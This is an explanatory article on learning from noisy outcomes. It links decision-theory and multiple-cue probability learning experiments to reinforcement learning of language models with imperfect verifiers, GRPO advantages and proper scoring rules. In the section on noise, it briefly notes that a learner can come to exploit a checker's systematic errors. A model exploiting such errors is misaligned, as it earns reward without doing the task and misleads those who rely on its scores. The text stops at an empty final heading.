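# Learning from noisy outcomes when tasks contain irreducible uncertainty

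## What a single outcome can and cannot teach

Learning from outcomes means making a judgment, seeing what happens and adjusting the next judgment. This is harder when chance affects the outcome, because the outcome then doesn't reliably show whether the judgment was good. Since the 1950s, psychologists have run experiments on how people cope with this. Researchers who train language models on forecasts, laboratory results and fallible automatic checks now face a similar problem.

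*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) includes a questionnaire case about a 55-year-old man who has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead, and the man dies. On these figures, the physician chose sensibly. If the five extra years go to patients who survive the surgery, the operation offers an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years, against 10 without it, and also relieves the pain. The man's death does not change that calculation. The paper quotes the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who wrote, "A decision is therefore a bet", and whether it was a good one depends only on the stakes and the odds.

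A single result can still teach something about the odds if they are uncertain. Baron and Hershey point out that drawing cards teaches people about the share of red cards in a deck if they don't know it, but not if they know the deck is ordinary and replace each card. They also wrote a version of the heart case in which one hospital study put the death rate at 12% and another at 4%, with no reason to prefer either. A death is three times as likely at 12% as at 4%, so a physician who began with even odds between the studies should be 75% confident in the higher figure after a patient dies. This raises the estimated risk for the next patient from 8% to 10%. (A survival would have lowered it to about 7.8%.) At 10%, the operation still offers 13.5 years against 10, so the physician should make the same choice again despite the higher estimate.

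### What the learner cannot predict

Irreducible uncertainty is the part of an outcome's variation that the learner cannot predict from any information available to it. The closest term in machine learning is aleatoric uncertainty, which researchers contrast with epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from ignorance.

The definition has to mention the learner because very little is random for every possible learner. As *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes, a die roll is deterministic given enough microscopic detail. It counts as random only for a model that does not track that detail. Some physical theories include inherent randomness, but it rarely matters to a physician or a forecaster. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifiers, points out that measuring an additional feature of each case can reduce uncertainty that had looked irreducible. If a scan could identify the heart patients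 likely to die in surgery, part of that 8% would no longer be chance for a physician who had the scan.

More data of the same kind may not reduce the uncertainty, though. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small construction. A learner must predict a label at place 1, where a hidden bit determines the answer, but all of its training data come from place 0, where the labels are fair coin flips independent of the bit. The learner gains no information about the bit from even a million examples at place 0, but a single example from place 1 would reveal it. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data the learner can get, which is why "available" belongs in the definition.

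The kind of information a learner receives matters for the same reason. With outcome feedback, the learner finds out after each judgment or answer what happened or whether the answer was right. This feedback is ambiguous whenever chance affects the outcome. According to *Effects of different feedback types on information integration in repeated monetary gambles*, a win in a gamble with 60:40 odds often looks like a sign of a good choice even when the other gamble was worth more on average.

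The alternative is to tell the learner something about the task. Psychologists use the term cognitive feedback for information about the task, about how the learner judges, and about how the two relate. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, treat these as separate components, the first of which is task information. In most of the experiments, the task consists of cues, observable facts that each predict the outcome imperfectly, and task information describes how strongly and in what form each cue relates to the outcome. The physician who knows the 8% figure has task information and therefore learns little from one more death.

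Even with complete information about a task, a judge's accuracy has a limit. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe how psychologists measure it. They find the weighted sum of the cues that best fits the outcomes, and take the correlation between the two as the predictability of the task. If that correlation is 0.8 and the cues combine additively, a judge who knows and applies every weight, and always makes the same judgment when the cues are the same, will still reach a correlation of only 0.8 with the outcomes.

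### Three things that go by the name of noise

A learner's scores can vary from one try to the next for three different reasons, though people tend to call all of the variation noise.

The outcome may be random, even for a perfect forecaster. A physician who knows that the risk of death is exactly 8% cannot say which patients will die.

The check may also misreport the outcome. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of such errors, gives the example of a program that marks mathematics by comparing strings of characters, and so may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". The task in this example has no randomness, and the error comes entirely from the check. Rejecting a correct answer is a false negative, and accepting a wrong one is a false positive. The survey also separates random errors, which affect correct answers (or wrong ones) regardless of their other properties,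 from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the answer, such as its format. A learner can come to exploit systematic errors but not random ones.

Finally, scores may vary because the learner's own answers differ in quality. A language model that tries the same problem eight times may get it right three times. The learner needs this variation, because without it there would be nothing to learn from.

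A standard identity in probability, the law of total variance, splits these apart. Write r for the score, or reward, that an answer receives. Then

Var(r) = Var(E[r given answer]) + E[Var(r given answer)]

The first term on the right measures how much the answers' average rewards differ, which captures the real differences between answers. The second measures how much the reward would vary if the learner gave the same answer repeatedly, averaged over all answers. This variation comes from random outcomes and random checking errors.

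Suppose a learner chooses equally often between two answers to a question. Answer A succeeds 60% of the time and answer B 50%, and the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average reward is 0.55, and each answer's own average is 0.05 away from it, so the difference between the answers contributes a variance of 0.05² = 0.0025. Chance adds to this, because a reward that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for A and 0.25 for B, or 0.245 on average. The difference between the answers therefore accounts for about 1% of the total variance of 0.2475, although A is clearly better and anyone choosing many times would want to know that.

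An unreliable check on a question with a definite answer is a much milder problem. Suppose one answer is right and the other wrong, the learner again picks each equally often, and the check randomly gives the wrong result 10% of the time for either answer. The right answer then earns an average reward of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1, and this difference still accounts for most of the variance in reward.

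| Situation | Average rewards of the two answers | Real differences | Chance | Real share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definite answer, perfect check | 1 and 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 100% |
| Definite answer, check errs 10% of the time | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 64% |
| Random outcome, perfect check | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.245 | 1% |

The 0.09 in the middle row is the kind of quantity that *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a paper on models that grade their own work, derives for a yes-or-no check. Once the question and the answer are fixed, only the verdict can vary.

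What each term in the formula includes depends on what one holds fixed. *MMR1* (2025), which applies the same identity to training models that reason about images and text, holds the chain of reasoning fixed and lets the final answer vary, so its leftover term includes chance variation in how the model gets from the reasoning to the answer. The rewards alone also can't be used to distinguish systematic errors from real differences. If a check wrongly accepts every answer that opens with a certain word, those answers have a higher average reward, and the error goes into the first term along with the real differences.

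### How many outcomes it takes

Trying answers A and B once each gives very little evidence about which is better. If A succeeds with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.5, the comparison correctly favors A with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, when A succeeds and B fails. It wrongly favors B with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and the two tie the other half of the time.

With n tries of each answer, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of √((0.24 + 0.25)/n), or 0.7/√n. A common rule of thumb for telling a difference from luck is that it should be at least two standard errors. The true difference is 0.1, which equals two standard errors when √n is 14 and n is 196, so it takes about 200 tries of each answer, or 400 in all. Even then, the measured difference will fall short of two standard errors about half the time, although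 B will come out ahead in only about one in 40 such comparisons.

The number of tries required grows with the square of the precision. If A succeeded 55% of the time instead of 60%, the learner would need about 800 tries of each. If the question has a definite answer and a perfect check, the learner needs only one try of each.

All of this assumes that the success rates stay constant. If they drift, old results become less informative, so the learner has to give more weight to recent ones. That requires a higher learning rate (the fraction of the latest error by which the learner moves its estimate), which makes the estimate more sensitive to luck.

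### How rewards train a language model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on scores from an automatic check of its answers. Gupta and Joshi trace the name to Tülu 3, a published training recipe, and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Most of RLVR's early successes were in mathematics and programming, where answers are right or wrong.

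Training starts from the model's policy, which is the probability it gives each possible answer. Given a prompt, the model draws a group of answers from this policy. A verifier, which is a program or model that checks the answers, gives each one a reward. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives running tests on code and checking a multiple-choice answer as typical examples of verification.

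A score of 1 is more informative on a question the model nearly always gets wrong than on one it always gets right, so the training program converts each answer's raw reward into an advantage. The advantage is how much better the answer scored than a baseline, usually the average of other answers to the same question. The program then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage's size. Over many prompts and small updates, the policy shifts towards whatever the verifier rewards.

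Methods differ mainly in how they get the baseline. An older one, Proximal Policy Optimization or PPO, trains a second model to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does without the second model, which is typically as large as the first, and takes the baseline from the group itself. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the advantage of answer i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

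If two answers in a group of four succeed, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. (In practice, programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that dividing by the standard deviation biases training when outcomes are random. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy, and usually adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

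Luck can make an update favour the worse answer. Suppose a group contains two copies of A, the answer that succeeds 60% of the time, and two of B, the one that succeeds 50% of the time, with each copy succeeding or failing independently. If both Bs succeed and only one A does, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 0.58 and the failure has −1.73. The As then total −1.15 and the Bs +1.15, so the update favours B. B outscores A in 24% of such groups, A outscores B in 39%, and they tie in the remaining 37%. Training can still find the better answer because more groups favour A than B, but it has to average over many groups.

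An experiment or election that happens once has one recorded result, and every forecast in the group is scored against it. Drawing sixteen forecasts instead of four gives a better picture of what the model tends to predict, but no more information about the event. The training program needs more questions to average out the luck in individual outcomes.

### Scoring a stated probability

When outcomes are random, the most useful answer is often a probability, which the verifier must then score against a single yes or no. The obvious scoring rule, a penalty equal to the distance between the stated probability and the result, encourages overconfidence. Under this rule, a forecaster who says 60% receives a penalty of 0.4 if the event happens and 0.6 if it does not. If the event's true probability is 60%, the expected penalty for stating a probability p is 0.6(1 − p) + 0.4p, or 0.6 − 0.2p. This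 is lowest at p = 1, so a forecaster who wants the smallest expected penalty will claim to be certain.

A proper scoring rule removes the temptation. It is a score for probability forecasts whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability, and it is strictly proper if no other report does equally well. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the two most familiar examples, both written as penalties, so that lower is better. With p as the stated probability and y as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not,

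Brier score = (p − y)²

Logarithmic score = −log(probability given to what happened)

A little algebra shows why the Brier score works. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first part, which vanishes at p = q. The second is the irreducible part, and everyone pays it. At q = 0.6 an honest forecast costs 0.24 on average and a claim of certainty costs 0.40. (The same pair of expected scores separates the better of two forecasters from the worse in an illustration from *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which tests language models on real events.)

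The logarithmic score has the same property but penalizes extreme mistakes much more heavily. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the logarithmic penalty is 4.6 (using natural logarithms). At 0.1%, the penalties are 0.998 and 6.9. In reinforcement learning, the reward is the negative of the penalty.

A proper scoring rule favours honest forecasts only on average. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and one forecaster honestly says 60% while another says 100%. If the event happens, the honest forecaster's squared error is 0.16 and the overconfident one's is 0. If it doesn't, their errors are 0.36 and 1. A single outcome therefore favours the overconfident forecaster with probability 60%, and it takes about 24 such events before the honest forecaster's expected lead reaches two standard errors.

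Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the events to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% should happen. A common measure, the expected calibration error, sorts forecasts into bins and averages the gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, with more weight on bins that hold more forecasts. This measure is not enough on its own, because a forecaster can achieve a small error with uninformative probabilities, as *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting rules from classifiers, warns.

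For that reason statisticians break the expected score into parts. In the version that Waghmare and Ziegel describe, it equals miscalibration, minus discrimination (how well the forecasts separate likelier events from less likely ones), plus the uncertainty of the outcomes themselves. Suppose half of the events have a true probability of 60% and the other half 50%. A forecaster who always says 55% has perfect calibration but no discrimination, and an expected Brier score of 0.2475. A forecaster who gives each event its true probability has an expected score of 0.245. The difference is only 0.0025, the same as between answers A and B.

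## The three-cue prediction experiments, where outcome feedback made people worse

In 1965, the psychologists Todd and Hammond showed 72 students at the University of Colorado cards with numbers on the back. The front of each card had a circle with a chord across it and a pointer on its edge. The students had to estimate the number from three cues: the size of the circle, the position of the chord and the position of the pointer. Some students learned the true number after every estimate. Others received information about how the cues worked, and their estimates were more accurate. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) lists this experiment among 315 publications on such tasks.

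In most of the experiments, a person saw the values of a few cues, such as A = 4, B = 6 and C = 1, predicted a number, and then saw the true number before moving on to the next trial. *The Effects of Feedback, Forecast, and Standard Error Information on Policy Decisions* (Callahan, 1990) explains that the cues usually had meaningless labels so that people could learn about the task only from the trials. The experimenter calculated the true number from a formula and, in many of the studies, added a random amount. That amount was irreducible uncertainty, and the experimenter knew exactly how much of it there was.

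### Splitting accuracy into its parts

Researchers measure accuracy in these tasks by achievement, the correlation between a person's judgments and the outcomes. In *Brunswik's Lens Model*, Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues give an example from 1955, in which ten clinical psychologists each judged the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to an inkblot test. The median achievement was 0.47. That figure doesn't show why the judgments weren't better. The inkblot features may have been poor cues, the clinicians may have given them the wrong weights, or they may have applied good weights erratically.

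The lens model equation separates these possibilities. (The name comes from an analogy, which Egon Brunswik developed, between the cues and a lens through which a person views something that is not directly visible.) Rose (1974), in *The Impact of Evaluative Feedback on Learning and Performance*, sets out the derivation, which is due to Tucker (1964). It starts by rescaling the outcomes and the judgments so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A regression then finds the weighted sum of the cues that best fits the outcomes, and another regression finds the one that best fits the person's judgments. This splits each into a fitted part, written with a hat, and a leftover part, Z:

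Outcome: Yₑ = Ŷₑ + Zₑ

Judgment: Yₛ = Ŷₛ + Zₛ

After the rescaling, the correlation between outcomes and judgments equals their covariance. The leftovers from a regression have no correlation with any weighted sum of the same cues, so the covariance has only two parts:

rₐ = Cov(Ŷₑ, Ŷₛ) + Cov(Zₑ, Zₛ)

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Writing Rₑ and Rₛ for the standard deviations of the two fitted parts, the leftovers have standard deviations of √(1 − Rₑ²) and √(1 − Rₛ²), which gives

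rₐ = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

The terms have the following meanings:

- rₐ is achievement.
- Rₑ is the predictability of the task, the correlation between Yₑ and Ŷₑ.
- Rₛ measures consistency. It is the correlation between the person's judgments and the weighted sum that fits those judgments best.
- G measures knowledge of the task. It is the correlation between the two weighted sums, and equals 1 if the person gives the cues the right relative weights.
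- C is the correlation between the two sets of leftovers. It is above zero if the person has learned something about the outcomes that a weighted sum can't capture, such as a curved relationship.

Suppose G and Rₑ are both 0.9 and C is 0. A person with a consistency of 0.70 has an achievement of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.57. If the person uses the same weights more steadily and consistency rises to 0.95, achievement rises to 0.77, even though the person knows no more about the task than before.

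Rₛ is a good measure of consistency only if the person's rule is close to a weighted sum. Someone who applies a curved rule perfectly consistently will still have an Rₛ below 1, and some of their skill will appear in C instead. With G at 0.9, Rₑ and Rₛ both at 0.6 and C at 0.5, achievement is 0.324 + 0.320 = 0.644, and about half of it comes from the term containing C. A researcher who knows the shape of the curve can avoid this problem by transforming the cue before fitting the weights.

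### Adding outcomes to task information

Todd and Hammond divided their students into three groups. One received outcome feedback, and another received a form of cognitive feedback that let students compare how much they relied on each cue with how strongly it predicted the number. The third group received both. Cognitive feedback was more useful than outcome feedback, and students who received both did no better than those who received cognitive feedback alone.

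In that experiment outcomes were merely redundant, but Hammond, Summers and Deane (1973) found that they could do harm. They gave 30 undergraduates outcomes after every trial, information about the properties of the task, or both. According to the abstract in Holzworth, outcome feedback "was not only unnecessary for improved performance but impeded performance as well". This is odd because students who received both could have ignored the outcomes and relied on the task information. Each condition probably had only about ten students, which is few for estimating the size of the effect. Callahan cites two later studies, by Steinman (1974) and by Hagafors and Brehmer (1983), that also found outcome feedback detrimental.

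Outcome feedback seems to lower consistency, the lens model term for how steadily people weight the cues from one trial to the next. Callahan reports that Schmitt, Coyle and King (1976) explained the harm this way. On a noisy trial, the true number differs from even the best possible prediction. People who respond by changing their weights will treat the same cues differently on the next trial. They can do this even when they have been told the correct weights, which would explain why outcome feedback hurt people who already had task information.

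Brehmer and Lindberg (1971) trained 96 high school students to predict a number from a single cue, then stopped showing them the outcomes. The correlation between the cue and the students' predictions rose. With one cue, this correlation equals Rₛ, apart from its sign. It rose because the students' predictions changed more in response to the same change in the cue. A low Rₛ can therefore reflect weak use of a cue as well as erratic use.

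Task information doesn't always help either. In *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, Castellan (1972) had 972 students predict which of two arrows would appear next from the shape of a figure (square or triangle) and the direction of its bars. All the students saw the outcome of each of 300 trials. Every 10 or 20 trials, many also saw a message about how well each cue predicted the arrows, how much they had relied on each cue, or what percentage of their predictions had been correct. None of these messages raised the share of correct predictions. The task had only four combinations of cues and two possible answers, so students only needed to know which arrow was likelier for each combination, and knowing each cue's precise weight would have helped little. Castellan also didn't test task information without outcomes, the condition in which Hammond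 and colleagues' students did best.

### Looking for an exact rule

The worst results came from a task with very little noise. Several research groups used the formula

Y = 0.8 sin x₁ + 0.4 sin x₂ + 0.2 sin x₃ + e

where the x's are the cues, Y is the true number and e is the random amount. Klayman (1983), in *Learning in a Probabilistic Environment*, reports that e accounted for between 12% and 75% of the variance in Y, depending on the study. Hoffman, Earle and Slovic (1981) used the 12% version, in which a person who knew the formula could reach a correlation of √0.88, or 0.94. After 200 trials with outcome feedback, the average person had reached 0.21. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance that the predictions account for, which is 88% for the best possible predictions and about 4% for the ones people made.

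The experimenters also tried to make the outcomes easier to use. In *Multidimensional Functional Learning (MFL) and Some New Conceptions of Feedback*, they let some learners choose the cue values, so that a learner could change one cue and see what happened, and showed others the cues in a systematic order. People still did not learn the task from trial-by-trial outcomes, but they did learn it from computer displays that showed both how the task worked and how they had been responding. Later researchers split such cognitive feedback into its parts to find out which ones helped people learn.

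The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer proposed an explanation in a 1980 review of this research, much of it his own. He argued that people expect one event to follow from another by an exact rule, so they form a hypothesis about the rule and test it against the outcomes. Noise eventually contradicts every hypothesis, including the correct one, so people discard each one and try another, often returning to one they have already rejected. Brehmer attributed the failure to a "lack of adequate schemata for handling the probabilistic aspect of the world", meaning that people have no ready way to think about a rule that holds only on average.

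Testing hypotheses this way would quickly eliminate the correct rule. Suppose the outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 and the predictability of the task is 0.8. The noise then has a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − 0.64) = 6. If the noise follows a bell curve, even a person using the correct rule will miss by more than 6 on about a third of trials. Someone who drops a rule the first time it misses by that much has only a 2% chance of keeping the correct one for ten trials.

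Two experiments support Brehmer's account fairly directly. Earle (1973), in a dissertation that Holzworth summarizes, gave people a task with one useful cue and one useless one. The outcome rose with the useful cue up to a point and then fell. Earle asked half of the participants to go by quick impressions and the other half to reason slowly, with pencil and paper. When the cue determined the outcome exactly, the people who reasoned did better. When Earle added enough noise to reduce the predictability to 0.95, so that noise made up only about 10% of the variance, the people who went by impressions did better. This is what one would expect if the people who reasoned were trying to find an exact rule.

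Peterson and Pitz (1985) prevented people from abandoning their hypotheses too soon by requiring them to keep the same cue weights for five trials in a row. Callahan reports that this improved their knowledge of the correct weights from outcomes alone. Averaging the errors from five trials cuts the standard deviation of the noise by more than half (a factor of √5), which gives people a much clearer test of their rule.

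Other evidence is harder to reconcile with the idea that people are inconsistent only because they expect an exact rule. In experiments with Kuylenstierna, Brehmer told people that the task was probabilistic, what sort of strategy to use and how much error to expect. This didn't make them more consistent, although their achievement improved because they estimated the relative weights of the cues better. Brehmer and Kuylenstierna suggested that people either can't find a suitable statistical strategy or can't carry it out once they know it. By the time of Callahan's review, nobody had shown experimentally what the limitation was.

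Callahan also describes how people tended to be very consistent when outcomes were highly predictable and less consistent when outcomes were noisy, even though the best strategy is always to be perfectly consistent. Noise would then lower achievement in two ways, by limiting how accurate anyone can be and by making people less consistent. If a person knows the right weights and their consistency equals the predictability of the task, Rₑ, their achievement is Rₑ². With a predictability of 0.9, they reach 0.81, which is close to the ceiling of 0.9. With a predictability of 0.5, they reach 0.25, which is only half of the ceiling.

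The pattern isn't universal. In three single-cue experiments, also from 1973, Brehmer found that students' judgments correlated more strongly with the cue than the outcomes did. The difference was greatest when the cue was weakest, because the students made more extreme predictions in those tasks. They treated a weak cue as if it were a stronger one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that noise simply makes people erratic.

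### Noise or curved relationships?

A serious objection to Brehmer's account is that the tasks people failed to learn were hard for a reason unrelated to noise. Hoffman, Earle and Slovic used the sine formula, and so, according to Klayman, did Hammond, Summers and Deane in the experiment where outcomes impeded performance. If a cue's values cover a single hump of a sine curve, the outcome is highest in the middle of the range and low at both ends, and the correlation between cue and outcome is zero. Someone who asks whether higher cue values go with higher outcomes will find no relationship, however many trials they see. Callahan cites Naylor and Clark (1968) for the observation that people start most tasks expecting this kind of positive, linear relationship.

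When relationships are linear, people learn them quite well from noisy outcomes. In Peterson, Hammond and Summers (1965), 57 people did a linear task with three cues and reached an achievement of about 0.73, out of a possible 0.83. Brehmer and Kuylenstierna (1978) used two cues with positive linear relationships to the outcome, and people passed 0.70, out of a possible 0.80, after 60 trials.

| Experiment | Relationships | Noise as a share of variance | Best possible correlation | Correlation reached | Trials |
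| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoffman, Earle and Slovic | Curved | 12% | 0.94 | 0.21 | 200 |
| Peterson, Hammond and Summers | Linear | 31% | 0.83 | 0.73 | 200 |
| Brehmer and Kuylenstierna | Linear | 36% | 0.80 | above 0.70 | 60 |

The linear tasks had roughly three times as much noise as the curved one, yet people came far closer to the ceiling on them, so an inability to cope with noise can't explain the gap. The tasks come from separate experiments with different participants and procedures, but the gap is so large that those differences are unlikely to account for most of it.

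People in the Peterson, Hammond and Summers experiment still fell short of the best possible predictions. Their judgments correlated about 0.85 with those predictions, and their consistency (Rₛ) was about 0.90. The correlation equals G × Rₛ, so G was about 0.85/0.90, or 0.94. The ideal weights for the three cues were 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and people's own weights averaged 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21. They had learned the order of importance but spread the weights somewhat too evenly. Inconsistency reduced their accuracy more than the wrong weights did. This fits the kind of error Brehmer describes, but the loss was small.

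De Klerk and Oppe (1972) varied both the shape of a relationship and the amount of noise in one experiment. Their 16 participants found a linear relationship easier to learn than a quadratic one, and more noise made the task harder. When the relationship was quadratic, participants first improved the linear part of their predictions and only later the curved part. Sixteen people are too few to settle how much each factor contributes, but the order in which they learned suggests why 200 trials might not be enough to learn three sine curves at once.

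People can also be less consistent when the rule is curved. Brehmer (1971) asked people to assign numbers to lines according to rules of different shapes. They were most skilled with a rising linear rule, less skilled with a falling one, and least skilled with U-shaped and inverted U-shaped rules. A drop in Rₛ on a curved task may therefore come partly from people struggling to carry out the rule, as well as from their changing it after each surprise.

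Outcome feedback can also be worse than cognitive feedback when there is no noise. Adelman (1981), in *Influence of Formal, Substantive, and Contextual Task Properties*, compared the two in tasks whose wording either did or didn't hint at how the cues worked. When the wording gave no hint, achievement was higher with cognitive feedback, even if the cues predicted the outcome perfectly. Outcome feedback gives people only the correct value on each trial, so they still have to work out which cues matter, how much, and how each relates to the outcome, which is hard even without random error.

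### Ten hours with a more natural task

Klayman thought the usual experiments were a poor model of how people learn outside the laboratory. In those experiments, the experimenter names a few cues and asks for "the right rule", and participants gain little from partial knowledge. In ordinary life, people have to discover the cues for themselves, and each one they find improves their predictions a bit.

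To test this, Klayman built a computer display of geometric figures, each with a circular zone around it. A point traveled across the screen in a straight line, and if it entered a figure's zone, the figure could make it stop. Twelve college students tried to predict where the point would stop, which was determined by a linear combination of six cues. The size and shape of the figure were obvious, but the students had to discover the other four, such as how closely the point approached the figure and whether it was traveling left or right. The pattern of lines inside each figure looked important but had no effect.

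The students spent about ten hours on the task over seven days. They alternated between half-hour sessions in which they could set up any experiment they liked and tests in which they made 16 predictions and earned more for closer ones. Their scores improved gradually until about the sixth day, and the improvement was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Six of the students also wrote daily hints for an imaginary beginner. Over time, the hints included more of the correct cues, while wrong ideas played a fairly small part and often lasted only briefly. The students rarely mentioned the relative weights of the cues, instead writing things like "the bigger it is, the sooner it stops".

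This shows that people can build up a useful rule from experience without first finding all of it. It is weaker evidence about noise because, as Klayman points out, the task had no explicitly random element. If a student repeated a setup, the point would stop in the same place. The uncertainty came from cues the students hadn't yet found, so more experience could reduce it. In the sine-curve experiments, by contrast, a person could never explain the last 12% of the variance. Klayman also had no comparison group with added noise or without the freedom to experiment, so the study can't show which feature of the task made the difference.

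### When the reported outcome is wrong

In all of these experiments, people saw the true outcome after each trial, even if it included a random amount. Connolly and Miklausich (1973) argued that people often develop practical judgment under worse conditions, because the outcome reports they receive also contain errors. A manager who learns from an inaccurate sales report has this problem even if sales are easy to predict.

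A learner may be unable to tell a random outcome from a misreported one. Suppose the cues determine the true number exactly, but reporting errors reduce the correlation between the reported and true numbers to 0.8. The learner sees the same scatter as in a task with correct reports and a predictability of 0.8. But a person who found the right weights and always applied them would reach a correlation of 1 with the true numbers in the first task and only 0.8 in the second. Misreporting doesn't reduce the maximum possible accuracy, so if it lowers achievement, it must do so by affecting how well people learn the weights or how consistently they apply them.

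Connolly and Miklausich gave people two simple judgment tasks with three levels of error in the feedback. People performed worse as the error increased, mainly because they applied what they knew less consistently. Some evidence also suggested that what people learned from more accurate feedback was more stable. Rose, whose thesis Connolly supervised, wrote that the only available study of the question was Miklausich's *The impact of error-prone feedback on learning in a multiple-cue decision problem* (1973).

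The damage therefore resembled what Schmitt, Coyle and King described for outcomes that were random but correctly reported. In both cases, people seem to have changed their rule in response to misses that carried no information about it. If the reporting errors are random and average out to zero, the remedy is again to keep the rule steady and adjust it only after many trials. Systematic errors are worse, because more trials would only make people more confident in the wrong weights.

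## Experiments on which kind of feedback helps

Many early experiments gave people several kinds of information at once. Students in Todd and Hammond's experiment, for example, saw both how strong each cue was and how much they relied on it, so it wasn't clear which kind of information had helped. Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor's 1989 review of this research split cognitive feedback into three parts, which Holzworth summarizes. Task information covers how the cues relate to the outcome, cognitive information covers how the person's judgments relate to the cues, and functional validity information covers how well those judgments fit the task.

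Suppose someone predicts how many games baseball teams will win from their hitting, pitching and fielding. The parts might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Part | What the person sees |
| --- | --- |
| Task information | Correct weights: hitting 0.5, pitching 0.4, fielding 0.1 |
| Cognitive information | Your weights so far: hitting 0.3, pitching 0.3, fielding 0.4 |
| Functional validity information | Correlation between your predictions and the actual wins: 0.6 |

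Castellan gave students feedback in a simple display. Some saw the words "OVER ALL TRIALS THE CUE WEIGHTS HAVE BEEN" above one number for each of the two cues. Others saw the weights they had been using themselves, and some saw both sets. Each message stayed on screen for five seconds.

Only task information shows people which weights to aim for. Someone who learns that they have been giving fielding a weight of 0.4 can't tell whether that is too much, and a correlation of 0.6 doesn't show them what to change. One might still expect the kinds of feedback to work best together, since a person who sees both their own weights and the task's can see exactly where they differ.

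The form of the task information also matters. Castellan describes a 1971 report by Hammond in which people had to learn a curved relationship. They did no better when the experimenter described it with a number derived from a correlation, but they improved when given a graph or a description in words. That makes sense because a correlation can miss a curved relationship, as in the sine-curve tasks.

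### Separating the parts

In a 1965 experiment, Newton asked people to predict students' grade averages from four cues, without showing them the outcomes. Five groups saw how well their predictions correlated with the real grades, and some also saw the correct cue weights, their own weights or both. According to Holzworth, accuracy improved significantly in the three groups that received task information, in this case how strongly each cue predicted the grades.

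Balzer and colleagues tested the division directly in 1992. They randomly assigned 133 undergraduates to five conditions: task information alone, cognitive information alone, both, all three parts, or no feedback. The students predicted the number of wins for major league baseball teams. A week later they returned, received their feedback and repeated the task. The researchers measured achievement (the correlation between predictions and outcomes) and how accurate the predictions were.

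All three groups with task information did significantly better than the group without feedback, but students who saw only how they had been judging did not. Adding the other parts of the feedback to task information brought no further improvement. Students' ratings of how understandable and helpful the feedback was did not vary with the kind they received.

This experiment had about 27 students in each condition, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from the other parts. The standard error of the difference between two groups of that size is about 0.27 standard deviations, so a difference must be more than half a standard deviation to reach two standard errors.

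A larger replication makes it less likely that the earlier experiment missed a sizeable benefit. *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance* (Balzer, Hammer and colleagues, 1994) used the same task and measures with 323 students. Its 16 conditions combined four kinds of content, two display formats (text and numbers, or graphs) and two levels of explanation. Again, students who received task information improved more than those who did not. The format and the extra explanation had little effect. With about 80 students for each kind of content, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would have reached two standard errors. However, the replication had no group without feedback, so the evidence that cognitive information is no better than no feedback comes from the smaller experiment.

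Steinmann (1976) found much the same with harder tasks. Twenty-four undergraduates learned three tasks, one with rising linear relationships, one with three inverted U-shapes, and one with a mixture of shapes. One group received information about the task, and the other also received information about their own judging, which made no difference. Both groups did very well, even on the curved tasks, which people rarely learn from outcomes alone.

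Not every experiment fits this pattern. Schmitt, Coyle and King, whose 1976 study found that seeing outcomes made people less consistent, also found that showing people their own weights helped if they had task information too and the outcomes were highly predictable. One would expect this if people corrected themselves by comparing their own weights with the right ones. Noise may hide the benefit of such corrections, or baseball predictions may have left little to correct once students knew the right weights.

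A year later, Schmitt, Coyle and Saari found a case in which task information worsened people's knowledge of the task. They gave 160 students a task with highly correlated cues, whose importance can sensibly be described in more than one way. Suppose cue A has a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome, and cue B has no effect on the outcome but has a correlation of 0.9 with A. B then has a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with the outcome, although its correct weight is zero once a person knows A. One group of students received regression weights, another received correlations, and a third received the product of the two. All three groups matched the correct weights less well than students who received no task information.

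### Gains across the whole literature

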